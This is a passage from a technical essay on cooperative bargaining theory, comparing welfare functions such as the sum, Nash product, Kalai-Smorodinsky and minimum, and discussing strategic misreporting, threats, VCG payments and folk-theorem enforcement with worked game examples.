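| | B: (4, 1) | S: (2, 2) | Even coin toss: (3, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | **5** | 4 | 4.5 |
| Nash product | 4 | 4 | **4.5** |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.5 | 0.5 | **0.75** |
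| Minimum | 1 | **2** | 1.5 |

No biased coin does better than the scores in bold. If the coin sends the players to B with probability p, the sum is 4 + p, which is highest when they always go to B. The minimum is 2 − p, which is highest when they always go to S. The product is 4 + 2p − 2p², which is highest at p = 1/2, an even toss. The even toss is also the only one that gives both players the same fraction of their best payoff, which is three quarters.

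Some of these results depend on the disagreement point. If the players expect to fall back on the equilibrium in which both randomize, they get 4/3 and 2/3 without an agreement. The product and the Kalai-Smorodinsky function still lead to the even toss. But the minimum is now applied to gains over a disagreement point that favours Player 1, and it leads to a coin that lands on B with probability 2/9, for payoffs of about 2.44 and 1.78.

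Welfare functions do rule out some outcomes. Stastny and colleagues describe a game with equilibrium payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11). An impartial function, which ignores who gets which payoff, gives (1, 11) the same score as (11, 1). But (15, 10) is better for both players than (11, 1), so no impartial function that respects Pareto improvements ranks (1, 11) above (15, 10). This argument doesn't work in Game 2, because swapping the payoffs at B gives (1, 4), and neither (1, 4) nor (2, 2) is better for both players.

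### What each function satisfies

Bargaining theorists usually defend a welfare function by listing conditions, or axioms, that it satisfies. The table follows the one in Stastny and colleagues' paper, except in its last row.

| | Sum | Nash product | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leads to a Pareto-optimal outcome | yes | yes | yes | if ties go to Pareto-optimal outcomes |
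| Impartial between the parties | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Doesn't depend on the units of each party's utility | no | yes | yes | no |
| Doesn't change when unchosen options disappear | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Improving an outcome never hurts anyone | no | no | only if M₁ and M₂ stay the same | only in a version with equal gains |

John Nash proved in 1950 that the product is the only function that satisfies the first four conditions if the parties can mix outcomes by lottery.

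The Kalai-Smorodinsky function violates the condition about unchosen options, known as independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose the players in Game 2 may not use any coin that favours B. The even toss is still allowed, and maximising the product still selects it. But the most that Player 1 can now get is 3 instead of 4, so the even toss would give Player 1 its full maximum and Player 2 only three quarters of its own. The Kalai-Smorodinsky function therefore lowers the chance of B to 2/7. Whether this is a flaw depends on whether a party should get less when its best available outcome becomes worse.

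The last condition, resource monotonicity, is harder to satisfy than it looks. If the Stravinsky concert is cancelled, S gives neither player anything, so all four functions lead to B and Player 1 gets 4. Restoring the concert makes no outcome worse for anyone. But Player 1's payoff then drops to 3 under the product and the Kalai-Smorodinsky function, and to 2 under the minimum, which gives Player 1 a reason to sabotage the concert.

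Stastny and colleagues say that both the Kalai-Smorodinsky function and the minimum satisfy this condition, but that is true only with qualifications. The Kalai-Smorodinsky function satisfies it when the improvement leaves each party's best possible payoff unchanged. The minimum satisfies it only in a version that gives both parties the same gain, even if that means throwing something away. With the concert cancelled, that version would give each player 1 and waste 3 of Player 1's 4, so restoring the concert would help both. The sum does no harm in this example, but if S's payoffs were (2, 4) instead of (2, 2), the agents would switch to S and Player 1 would lose 2.

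### Utilities without a common unit

The zero and the unit of a utility function are arbitrary, like those of a temperature scale. Dividing all of Player 1's payoffs by 4 therefore doesn't change Player 1's preferences. After this rescaling, B gives payoffs of (1, 1) and S gives (0.5, 2).

The sum now favours S (2.5, against 2 at B), and the minimum favours B (1, against 0.5 at S). Each function now favours the outcome that the other favoured before, although both players would still make all the same choices. For every coin, the product is a quarter of what it was, so the even toss still scores highest. The Kalai-Smorodinsky function doesn't change, because each player's fraction of its best payoff is the same as before.

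Principals who want to use the sum or the minimum must therefore agree on how to compare their utilities. For the sum, they need to know whether Player 1 gains more by going to B than Player 2 loses. For the minimum, they need to know who is worse off, or who has gained less relative to the disagreement point.

Some economists think such comparisons are possible for people. Ng defends them in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* with an idea from the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth, the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice. If each such increase counts as one unit for everyone, we can add up happiness across people. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk observe that a more sensitive person then gains more from the same rise in income. Greaves doubts that the number of noticeable steps between two states measures how much the difference matters. Even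 if the method works for people, it is hard to see how to apply it to two firms or two town councils.

A common scale would also help set the weights in Harsanyi's theorem. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that the weights must be equal if well-being is comparable between people and it makes no moral difference who has which level of it. Philosophers disagree about whether the theorem presupposes comparisons of well-being between people or produces them. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think it does neither, because the weights only convert each party's scale into the group's.

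### Range and variance normalization

The principals can put their utilities on a standard scale by rule, without comparing how much each party cares. The simplest method is range normalization, which gives each party's worst outcome 0 and its best outcome 1. In Game 2, Player 1's payoffs become 1 at B and 0.5 at S, and Player 2's become 0.5 at B and 1 at S. The total is 1.5 at B, at S, and for every coin toss between them. The rule therefore removes the advantage Player 1 had under the original sum, but it doesn't choose an outcome.

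This method is easy to apply and limits each party's influence on the result, since no party can claim that an outcome is worth more than 1 to it. It works like a vote in which everyone scores the options on the same scale. However, extreme scores have the most influence. If Player 1 claims that S is worthless to it, B wins by 1.5 to 1. If Player 2 also claims that B is worthless, the totals are tied again at 1 each, but the reports no longer show that both players would accept either concert. In larger groups, voters who exaggerate in this way end up sorting the options into acceptable and unacceptable, as in approval voting, which some voting theorists consider a good system anyway.

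Range normalization is also sensitive to options that nobody will choose. Suppose a third venue would give Player 1 a payoff of 8 and Player 2 a payoff of 0. Its normalized total is 1. Because Player 1's best payoff is now 8, B is worth only 0.5 to Player 1 and S only 0.25. S now has a higher total than B, 1.25 to 1.

Variance normalization divides each party's utilities by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread around their average. Owen Cotton-Barratt argued for it in 2013, and the philosopher William MacAskill has favoured it for combining moral theories when a person is unsure which is right. If a party exaggerates, its reported utilities spread more widely, so the division shrinks them more. This argument suits a large group in which each report slightly changes the chances of many outcomes.

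It gives less protection against exaggeration in Game 2, where a single report can decide the result. If all four cells of the table are equally likely, the standard deviations are about 1.66 for Player 1 and 0.83 for Player 2, and honest reports lead to a tie. If Player 1 instead claims that S is worthless to it, B wins by about 3.5 to 2.4, so Player 1 still gains by exaggerating.

The standard deviation also depends on how likely each outcome is. If the parties expect to meet at B half the time, at S a quarter of the time and to miss each other otherwise, S scores about 4.03 and B about 3.83. If they swap the chances of B and S, B scores higher by the same margin. So the parties need to agree on probabilities before they can compare their utilities, and whoever chooses the probabilities can decide the result.

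### Flat frontiers

Weighted sums have another limitation, which no choice of units removes. Suppose two parties divide a dollar and each party's payoff is its share. If Party 1 gets x, the weighted sum is

a₁x + a₂(1 − x) = a₂ + (a₁ − a₂)x.

With equal weights, the score is the same for every split. If a₁ is larger than a₂, even slightly, the score is highest when Party 1 gets the whole dollar, and if a₂ is larger, it is highest when Party 2 does. No weights make the even split the unique best choice, but the product of the two shares, x(1 − x), is highest at the even split, x = 1/2.

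The problem comes from the shape of the Pareto frontier, the set of all Pareto-optimal payoff pairs. On a graph of the two payoffs, the frontier for the dollar is a straight line. The points where a weighted sum equals its highest attainable value also form a straight line, which either coincides with the frontier or touches it at one end. If a frontier curves outward, the right weights can select a single point on the curve.

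Game 2 also has a flat frontier, running from B to S. If Player 1 has a weight of 1 and Player 2 a weight of 2, then B, S and every coin toss between them, fair or biased, have a weighted sum of 6. With any other ratio of weights, either B or S alone has the highest sum. An observer who sees the players toss a fair coin can therefore describe them as maximizing a weighted sum, but couldn't have used that sum to predict the odds they would choose.

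One fix is to choose the weights at random. Before dividing the dollar, the parties toss a coin to decide whose payoff gets all the weight. Each party's expected payoff is then 50 cents, although one of them will get the whole dollar. For Game 2, they could choose with equal probability between weights of 1 and 1, which lead to B, and weights of 1 and 3, which lead to S. Their average payoffs would be 3 and 1.5, the same as from the even toss. The method suits parties who rank lotteries by expected payoff, but it doesn't help someone who wants the dollar itself split evenly.

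Another repair is to maximize the equal-weight sum first and break ties with a second objective. If the second objective is one party's payoff, that party gets the whole dollar. If it is the lower of the two payoffs, the parties split the dollar evenly, but they are then using a welfare function that isn't a weighted sum.

Some frontiers have points that can only be selected with an ordered tie-break. Where a flat stretch runs smoothly into a curve, any weights that make the joining point optimal also make the whole flat stretch optimal. A tie-break in favour of one party can select the joining point, but randomizing can't, because the point isn't an average of other points the parties could reach.

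Harsanyi's premises explain why weighted sums have this weakness. If a group ranks lotteries by expected utility and finds B and S equally good, it must also find a coin toss between them equally good. The product is 4 for both B and S but 4.5 for the coin toss, so a group that maximizes it violates the premise. The economist Peter Diamond questioned that premise in 1967. One can reasonably prefer the toss because it gives each party a fair chance.

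However, agents that prefer the toss might never get to a concert. If the coin lands on S, accepting it scores 4 and tossing again scores 4.5, so agents that recalculate the product from scratch will toss again. They will do the same if it lands on B. The principals can avoid this by applying the product once, to the whole plan, and having the agents accept the result of the toss.

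## Why principals would accept a common objective, and how they could tilt it

A principal will accept a common objective only if it expects to do better with one than without. The terms it can get depend on its alternatives and on what it says it wants, so a principal that can change those alternatives or misstate its goals can change the terms.

### Compared with fighting

The simplest reason to agree is that fighting may be worse. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines two groups racing to build the first artificial general intelligence, which would let the winner impose its values on the future. Deep ecologists want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them, while animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering even if most habitats disappear. Each group has an even chance of winning and values winning at 100 and losing at 0, so the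 race has an expected value of 50 for each.

But the ecologists may care more about variety and large animals than about the number of insects. The welfarists could then remove 60 percent of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, and keep some of every kind. If each group finds this result 60 percent as good as winning, both gain 10 by settling, even if neither cares about the other's goal.

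Compromise works because each group can give up what matters least to it. Tomasik notes that some goals don't allow this. A group that wants only paperclips and a group that wants only staples gain nothing from a guaranteed split if they are indifferent to risk. A group may even prefer to gamble if it believes that the value of a happy brain grows with the square of the brain's size. Half of all matter is then worth a quarter as much to the group as all matter, while an even chance of getting everything is worth half as much. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

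The parties also have to agree roughly on how likely each is to win a conflict. Tomasik cites the political scientist James Fearon for the claim that two states with perfect information should always prefer negotiation to war. Real opponents judge their chances differently, and each has a reason to exaggerate its strength. In Tomasik's example, a compromise that gives the welfarists A gives the ecologists 100 − A²/100, so the highest equal payoff is about 62 each. If both groups believe they have a 70 percent chance of winning, no compromise will satisfy them both.

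### Compared with a treaty or a series of trades

Parties can avoid a fight without agreeing on a common objective. The two towns on the river could sign a treaty that lists the permitted gate settings for every month and water level. Inspectors could easily check compliance, and the towns would never have to compare the value of a harvest with the value of a catch. But if a landslide halved the river's flow and the treaty didn't cover landslides, the managers would have no guidance. A formula that scores the harvest and the catch would still let them rank their options.

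The formula has this advantage only if the managers go back to it. If the towns used it just once, to choose a timetable, the timetable can have the same gaps as a treaty. The formula can have gaps too. If the landslide threatens to flood houses, a score based only on crops and fish will be a bad guide for the managers. And in an unprecedented situation, each manager has to estimate what the options would do, which leaves more room to favour one town than a list of gate settings would.

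The towns could also wait and bargain over each conflict as it arises. Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill's *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025) gives an example of such a trade. Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, so Bob starts recycling and Annie stops littering. They need no common measure of welfare, and each can check beforehand that the deal is worthwhile.

In a separate bargain, however, each side must have something to offer at the time. The downstream town may badly need water in a month when the upstream town needs nothing from it. Under a common objective, the upstream town gives up the water anyway, because it expects to benefit in other months. Separate bargains also take time, and each one gives both sides a new chance to hold out for more. Forethought expects superintelligent advisers to make bargains easy to reach and contracts binding. If so,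 separate bargains would become more attractive relative to a common objective.

### Agreeing before the roles are known

Principals may find it easier to agree on a rule while they don't know which of them it will favour. Suppose two principals will play many rounds of Game 2, and a coin toss before each round decides who gets Player 1's payoffs. If they maximize the sum, they always go to B, and each averages 2.5 per round. If they maximize the lower payoff, they go to S and each averages 2. Tossing a coin to choose between the concerts gives each an average of 2.25. Both principals therefore prefer maximizing the sum, although they would disagree if their roles were fixed.

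This works even if the roles aren't evenly distributed. At B, a principal gets 4 in Player 1's role and 1 in Player 2's role, so it prefers B to a certain 2 as long as it expects to be Player 1 more than a third of the time. But some principals always have the same role, as the upstream town does. Even a principal that didn't know its role when it agreed may want to leave the agreement once it finds out.

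A party that expects to grow stronger also has a reason to wait. Tomasik thinks the small movement to reduce wild-animal suffering could grow a lot, so he would not want it to settle early for too little. He compares it to a start-up deciding whether to sell. Waiting can go wrong, as it did for Groupon, which turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that by 2012. In March 2026, a commenter on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* argued for settling early. Since the United States and China do not know which will win the race to build advanced AI, the commenter said, both would be better off with a deal that preserves some minimum of future influence for each.

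### An obvious place to meet

The economist Thomas Schelling used the term "focal point" for an option that people settle on because each expects the others to expect it. For example, two people who lose each other in a shop may both go to the main entrance without having arranged it. Similarly, *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) describes adversaries who interpret each other's behaviour and consider what expectations their own actions will create. "Maximize the total" could be a focal point for bargainers because it is one of the few possible agreements that can be stated in three words, and a party that asks for an exception has to explain why it should get one.

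In Game 2, however, the sum, the minimum and the even coin toss are all easy to state, so none of them is the obvious choice. Clifton describes the same problem in an asymmetric version of Chicken. Taking turns seems fair but gives Player 1 an average payoff of 1.75 and Player 2 only 0.5. The players could equalize their payoffs by playing one outcome twelve times for every seven of the other. Or Player 2 could demand more than either rule gives it, because it can hurt Player 1 more than Player 1 can hurt it.

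With three or more parties, there are even more candidates. Tomasik lists three rival ways to extend two-party bargaining theory, each with its own axioms, and says only that one of them might become a focal point.

### Terms that follow power

Clifton's Player 2 bases its demand on power instead of fairness, and Tomasik expects power to decide the terms. If the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning a fight, they will refuse any compromise worth less than 80 to them, while the welfarists will accept anything worth more than 20. Tomasik applies the Nash product and gets about 34 for the welfarists and 88 for the ecologists. With even odds, the same curve and formula would give the welfarists about 61 and the ecologists about 63.

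A party can also act to move the disagreement point. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his bargaining theory to situations in which threats can play a role. Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, describe his model as a game with two stages:

1. Each player independently chooses a threat, which is what it will do if the talks fail. The payoffs from the two threats together become the disagreement point.
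2. The players then receive the outcome that maximizes the Nash product, measured from that point.

In Game 2, every coin toss between B and S satisfies V₁ + 2V₂ = 6, so each extra unit for Player 2 costs Player 1 two. If the disagreement payoffs are d₁ and d₂, the Nash product gives Player 1 an average of

3 + (d₁ − 2d₂)/2.

Player 1 therefore wants to maximise d₁ − 2d₂, and Player 2 wants to minimise it. Each does best by threatening to insist on its favourite concert. These threats put the disagreement point at (0, 0) and lead to the even toss, which gives Player 1 a payoff of 3 and Player 2 a payoff of 1.5.

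Suppose that Player 2 can also wreck both concerts, leaving Player 1 with a payoff of −2 and Player 2 with −0.5. If Player 2 threatens to do this, the formula gives only 2.5 to Player 1 and 1.75 to Player 2, and the coin lands on B a quarter of the time instead of half. Player 2 gains from the threat even though nobody carries it out and doing so would hurt Player 2 too. A threat helps Player 2 if it would lower Player 1's payoff by more than twice as much as Player 2's, and this one would lower it by four times as much. A threat that would lower both payoffs by 0.5 would worsen Player 2's terms.

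Nash's model assumes that players can bind themselves to their threats, so Player 1 can't object that Player 2 would never wreck the concerts. In a 1994 Nobel seminar, published as *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), Harsanyi explained that players in a cooperative game can make enforceable agreements and irrevocable threats.

Abreu and Pearce replace the assumption with reputation. Their players collect payoffs in each round while they bargain, and either one has a small chance of being a stubborn type who follows a fixed plan. Normal players imitate the stubborn ones. As the chance of stubbornness approaches zero, a player can guarantee itself almost exactly its payoff in Nash's model by demanding that share in every round, refusing anything less, and carrying out Nash's threat until the other side gives in. In a later paper, *A Dynamic Reinterpretation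 of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015), they note that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in such repeated settings than in Nash's original one.

The 2007 result requires enforceable contracts. Abreu and Pearce say that without them, many divisions remain possible even when players can build reputations. Principals who can rely only on punishing each other should therefore expect threats to influence the terms, but they can't use Nash's model to predict the exact outcome.

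### The case for impartial weights

On an opposing view, everyone can accept a common objective only if it gives the parties equal weight whatever their strength. One party's greater ability to hurt another may give the weaker party a reason to comply, but it doesn't make the terms fair. John Rawls objected to bargaining theories of justice because they reward each party for its threat advantage. Harsanyi proposed judging social arrangements as if one had an equal chance of being anyone, which leads to equal weights. A practical argument for equal weights is that terms based on power give each party a reason to spend its resources on weapons and to reopen the agreement whenever it gets stronger.

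Tomasik accepts that weighting by power conflicts with common ideas of fairness and democracy, but he thinks it is unavoidable. In his example, the terms for equally strong parties would give the ecologists about 63. If they expect 80 from a fight, they will refuse. Impartial weights are therefore most promising for parties who are about equally strong, who don't yet know how strong they will be, or who would not use their strength against each other. In other cases, the stronger party may have no reason to accept impartial weights, even if it ought to.

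Ray and Vohra (2024) study bargaining in which groups of parties can threaten to break away. The solution they derive from axioms falls between the two positions. The agreement must give such a group enough to make it stay, but the parties don't subtract what the group could get on its own before they multiply their gains. Tomasik's case has only two parties, but the same rule can be applied to their fight. The ecologists then get exactly the 80 they need, and the welfarists get about 45 instead of 34. Power still guarantees the stronger side a minimum, but no share of the gains above it.

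### Misstated utilities

A weak party can still improve its terms by lying about what it wants. Clifton sets aside the problem of getting players to reveal their utility functions truthfully, but principals who combine their utilities can't ignore it.

Suppose the players of Game 2 agree to maximize the sum of their reported payoffs. If both report honestly, the sum is 5 at B and 4 at S, so they choose B. If Player 2 triples its numbers, it reports 3 for B and 6 for S. The sum is then 7 at B and 8 at S, so they choose S, and Player 2's true payoff is 2 instead of 1. Player 2 has hidden its true goals while openly doing exactly what the agreement requires. If the players instead agree to maximize the smaller of their two reported payoffs, honest reports lead to S, and Player 1 can gain by dividing its numbers by 4, which leads them to choose B.

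Tripling has no effect under the Nash product, which doesn't depend on units, but Player 2 can still gain by changing the proportions between its reported payoffs. If the disagreement point is (0, 0) and Player 2 claims that B is worthless to it, the product becomes (2 + 2p)(2 − 2p), where p is the chance of B. This is highest when p is 0, so Player 2 gets 2 instead of the 1.5 from the even toss. Player 1 can gain in the same way by claiming that S is worthless. If both lie, the result is the even toss again.

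### Paying for the loss one causes

The economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed a method that puts honest reporting in each party's interest. The parties choose the option with the highest total reported payoff, and each party then pays an amount equal to the loss that its participation causes the others, according to their reports. The method requires money, or something like it, that the parties value in the same unit as their payoffs.

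With honest reports in Game 2, the players go to B. Without Player 1, Player 2 would have gone to S and received 2 instead of 1, so Player 1 pays 1. Player 2 pays nothing, because Player 1 would have gone to B anyway. If Player 2 triples the payoffs it reports, the players go to S, and Player 2 must pay 2, the amount Player 1 loses.

| | Both report honestly | Player 2 triples its numbers |
|---|---|---|
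| Outcome | B | S |
| Player 1, after payment | 4 − 1 = 3 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| Player 2, after payment | 1 − 0 = 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| Net total | 4 | 2 |

Player 2 now pays 2 for a change that is worth only 1 to it. More generally, a player's report affects its payment only by changing the outcome, and the payment then equals what the others lose from that change. An honest report already produces any change worth more to the player than this payment, and the player is better off without any change worth less.

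An outsider must keep Player 1's payment, or the players must destroy it. If Player 2 received it, Player 2 could multiply the numbers it reports by just under two, and the players would still go to B, but the payment would rise from 1 to nearly 2. With honest reports, the players have a total of 5 at B and lose 1 to the payment, which leaves 4. They could have had the same total by going to S with no reports or payments.

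A theorem that Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite published in 1983 shows that a cleverer scheme won't always remove this kind of loss. It concerns a seller and a buyer, for example two towns trading a water right. Each knows what the right is worth to itself but has only probabilities for the other's value, and their possible values overlap. The theorem says that no procedure can do all of the following:

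- complete the sale whenever the buyer values the right more than the seller does
- make honesty each side's best policy if the other is honest
- leave each side willing to take part after it learns its own value
- run without money from outside.

If both values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the best procedure that meets the last three conditions completes the sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. The parties lose about 16 percent of the possible gains from trade. They can avoid this loss if they commit before they learn their values, because schemes exist that satisfy the other three conditions and keep all the money between the parties. This is another advantage of agreeing early, but it requires shared probabilities and some way to hold a party to the deal after it learns it would rather leave.

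### Preferences and commitments adopted for profit

A principal can also tilt the common objective in its favor without lying, by changing what it wants. Suppose Player 2 trains itself, or builds a successor, to dislike Bach so much that B is worth −1 to it instead of 1. The sum of the players' payoffs is now 3 at B and 4 at S, so they choose S, which is what the old Player 2 wanted. An auditor who checked Player 2's report would find it accurate.

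Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments discourage this too, because Player 2 would owe 2 for moving the outcome to S even if its dislike of Bach is real. By its original preferences, it would end up with 0 instead of 1. But the payments don't help against a commitment to do harm. Suppose Player 2 commits to causing Player 1 damage worth 3 if they go to B, at no loss to itself. B is then worth only 1 to Player 1, so both players honestly report that they prefer S. Player 2 gets 2 and pays nothing, because choosing S no longer makes Player 1 worse off.

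Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of the 2025 essay, warns that groups could modify themselves, or make binding commitments, to produce things that others consider bad unless those others hand over resources. In the essay's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of them. Whether Bob gives in or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice.

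The parties could agree to ignore preferences and commitments that someone adopted to win concessions, but they would then have to decide which ones those are. If the downstream town says it will stop selling electricity unless it gets more water, it may be making a threat, or it may only be declining a trade that no longer suits it. To tell the two apart, the towns need to agree on what each owes the other without a deal, and they might have to bargain over that too.

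Threats do the most damage when they are carried out, and Clifton shows how this can happen even when it is the worst outcome for both sides. Suppose the target loses 1 by giving in and 4 if the threat is carried out. It will give in only if it thinks there is more than a one-in-four chance that the threatener is committed to following through. A threatener who believes the target puts this chance at 40 percent will commit. If the target actually puts it at 10 percent, it will refuse, and the threatener will carry out the threat. If both sides shared an estimate and knew they did, the threatener would commit only when the target was going to give in.

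Moorhouse and MacAskill, writing for Forethought, argue that even a small risk of executed threats could remove much of the expected value of a world in which groups with different values bargain. The danger is greatest if bad outcomes weigh more heavily than good ones, or if they take fewer resources to produce. Groups with scruples may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that all sides would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that it would be stable. Their argument explains how the loss could occur but gives little basis for estimating its likelihood. They say that they haven't studied threats in depth, and that others are reluctant to publish on the subject because learning about it can make threats more likely.

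### Groups that always want more

Even without threats, compromise may offer some groups very little. In Forethought's most hopeful case, a group with ordinary tastes gets the Milky Way, and a group of utilitarians who want as much happiness as possible gets every other galaxy within reach. Both get nearly everything they want because the first group is satisfied with one galaxy.

Groups have less to gain from trade if both value resources linearly, so that twice the resources are always twice as good, and neither minds when or where it gets them. If each group has half the resources and wants to use them for something the other finds worthless, they gain only by pooling them for a hybrid use that serves both goals. Pooling gives each group twice as much of the hybrid as its own half would buy, so each must value the hybrid more than half as much as its own favourite use. Forethought thinks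 such hybrids are unlikely when each group's ideal is very specific. Groups with similar values may even have less to trade. For example, two people who both care about worship but follow different gods can offer each other less than either could offer an environmentalist.

Forethought also expects linear preferences to become more common as people get richer, because people satisfy their limited wants first and then spend on wants that have no limit. So the same bargaining rule could produce smaller gains later than it would now.

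Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* reaches a more hopeful conclusion for large groups. In its example, each of a million people most wants simulations of themselves but also values a shared good, called "consensium", a thousandth as much. If everyone pays for consensium, each person gets a million times as much of it as they could buy alone, and is a thousand times better off by their own standards than if everyone had bought simulations. Two equal parties need a hybrid that each values more than half as much as its favourite use, but a million equal parties need a shared good that each values only more than a millionth as much. Compliance is harder in large groups, however. One person who switches to buying simulations gains their full value and loses only a thousandth as much, because everyone else is still paying for consensium.

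## Which welfare optima punishment can enforce

Punishment can hold a principal to an agreement only if the principal gets more by complying than it would under the punishment. Game 1 meets this condition, because each player gets 2 from cooperation and 1 from mutual defection. But maximizing a welfare function can leave one principal worse off than it would be on its own, and no threat will keep that principal in the agreement.

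### The folk theorem

Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem because several of them found it independently in the early 1950s. It concerns games that the same players repeat with no fixed end. Theorists usually multiply a player's discounted total by 1 − δ, so a payoff of 2 in every round averages 2. If the players could reach a pair of average payoffs by mixing outcomes, and each player gets more than its minimax value, then the repeated game has a Nash equilibrium with those payoffs when the players are patient enough.

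Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) prove this version in a few lines in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. Everyone plays their part until someone deviates, and from then on the others hold the deviator to its minimax value. The deviator gains once and loses in every later round, so the losses outweigh the gain if it cares enough about the future. Fudenberg and Maskin let the players follow a random draw that everyone can see. Players without one can get as close as they like to the same average payoffs by alternating between outcomes.

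James Friedman's version, from 1971, uses a simpler threat. After a deviation, everyone returns for good to a Nash equilibrium of the single round, so the theorem covers only agreements that pay each player more than that equilibrium does. In Game 1 this makes no difference, since mutual defection is both the single-round equilibrium and the worst punishment available. (Whether punishers would carry out harsher threats is a further problem.)

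Punishment can enforce a welfare optimum only if every principal gets more there than its minimax value and cares enough about later rounds. The first requirement is the participation condition. A principal that gets less than its minimax value can do better by ignoring the agreement, however patient it is. Clifton and Riché assume the participation condition when they prove, in *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, that their agents form a learning equilibrium. They need no condition on patience because they measure payoffs as long-run averages.

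Game 2 meets both conditions. Player 2 gets 1 at B, more than their minimax value of 2/3, and Player 1 gets 2 at S, more than their minimax value of 4/3. The players don't need to be patient, because B and S are both equilibria of a single round. A player who departs from an agreed sequence of concerts gets 0 in that round, and can gain only if the departure changes what the other player does later. So the folk theorem doesn't help the players choose among the sum, the product and the minimum.

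### How patient the players must be

In Game 1, a player who defects against a cooperator gains 1 immediately. If the other player responds by defecting forever, the deviator then gets 1 instead of 2 in every later round. A loss of 1 in every later round is worth δ + δ² + δ³ + …, or δ/(1 − δ), so the threat deters when

1 ≤ δ/(1 − δ), which means δ ≥ 0.5.

*Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) gives the general form of this inequality: a player's largest possible gain from deviating in one round must be at most δ/(1 − δ) times the difference between its agreed payoff and its punishment payoff. The inequality must hold for each player separately, so one player's patience doesn't compensate for another's impatience.

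Shorter punishments require more patience. If both players defect for two rounds and then return to cooperation, the loss is δ + δ², which reaches 1 only when δ is about 0.62.

| Rounds of mutual defection | Smallest δ that deters |
|---|---|
| 1 | none below 1 |
| 2 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.51 |
| Permanent | 0.50 |

One round of punishment is never enough, because the deviator gains 1 in the current round and loses only 1 in the next, which is discounted. Most of the benefit of a longer punishment comes from the first few rounds, so players with a δ of 0.7 have little reason to threaten permanent defection.

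Tit-for-tat can end a punishment after one round and still deter deviation at δ = 0.5, because it returns to cooperation only after the deviator has cooperated against a defector. The deviator gets 0 instead of 2 in that round, so it gains 1 by deviating and then loses 2δ.

The economist Binmore (2007), in *The Origins of Fair Play*, describes a permanent punishment used in the Antwerp diamond market. Traders there hand each other stones to examine without written contracts, and any suspicion of misconduct permanently excludes a trader. Binmore finds such severity rare among members of the same social group, because the next offender may be a friend, a relative or oneself.

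Parties can also make punishment more effective by responding sooner. Suppose each town on the river values next year only 30 percent as much as this year. If the towns inspect the gates once a year and their payoffs resemble Game 1, δ is 0.3 and even permanent punishment does not deter cheating. With monthly inspections, δ from one month to the next is about 0.90, and two months of retaliation are enough to deter it. The towns value the future no more than before, but a town that cheats now gains for one month instead of twelve before the others respond.

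Punishment can also fail when the players know which round is last. In the last round of Game 1, nobody can punish a defection later, so both players defect. Defecting in the round before then carries no penalty either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fudenberg and Maskin show that cooperation can survive in a long game with a fixed end if each player thinks there is a small chance that the other will punish a defection even when doing so lowers their own payoff. Game 2 doesn't have this problem, because the players can follow a schedule of concerts to the last round without any threat of punishment.

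### A total that punishment cannot reach

The participation condition can fail even in a simple game. Suppose Player 1 can give up 1 unit of payoff to raise Player 2's payoff by 3, and Player 2 can give up 2 units to raise Player 1's payoff by only 1.

| | Player 2 helps | Player 2 doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 helps** | 0, 1 | −1, 3 |
| **Player 1 doesn't help** | 1, −2 | 0, 0 |

The sum of payoffs is highest, at 2, when only Player 1 helps. But Player 1 then gets −1 in every round, and it can always secure 0 by refusing to help. Player 2 can't deter that refusal, because its worst punishment is to withhold its own help, which it already does.

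The players can try to keep some of the total by both helping part of the time. If Player 1 helps in a fraction p of rounds and Player 2 in a fraction q, their average payoffs are q − p and 3p − 2q, and the total is 2p − q. For Player 1 to get more than 0, q must be larger than p. The total is then less than p, so it stays below 1, half the total when only Player 1 helped. Choosing the rounds at random gives the same result, because average payoffs depend only on the average amount of help.

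Within this limit, the other welfare functions still select outcomes that both players can accept. In each case, Player 2 always helps, and a die roll that both can see determines when Player 1 must help. The disagreement point is (0, 0). The last column assumes that nobody helps again after any refusal.

| | Player 1 helps | Payoffs | Total | Smallest δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash product | 5/6 of the time | 1/6, 1/2 | 2/3 | 0.86 |
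| Minimum | 3/4 of the time | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.89 |

The Kalai-Smorodinsky function gives the same result as the product if each player's best payoff includes only agreements that the other would accept.

These agreements require much more patience than cooperation in Game 1. Under the Nash product, Player 1 saves 1 by refusing to help and then loses only 1/6 per round. Under the minimum, the players divide the gains equally but need slightly more patience, because Player 2 gives up the most in each round and gets less in return than under the product. If the players aim for a total closer to 1, Player 1's share shrinks toward 0 and the required δ rises toward 1. At a δ of 0.95, Player 1 must average at least about 0.05, which limits the total to about 0.89.

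The product and the minimum meet the participation condition here because they measure gains from (0, 0), which is also the pair of minimax values. They can fail it if the disagreement point is lower. For example, if the principals expect a breakdown in talks to leave Player 1 with −1 and Player 2 with 0, maximizing the product gives payoffs of (−1/4, 3/2), and Player 1 would do better by never helping.

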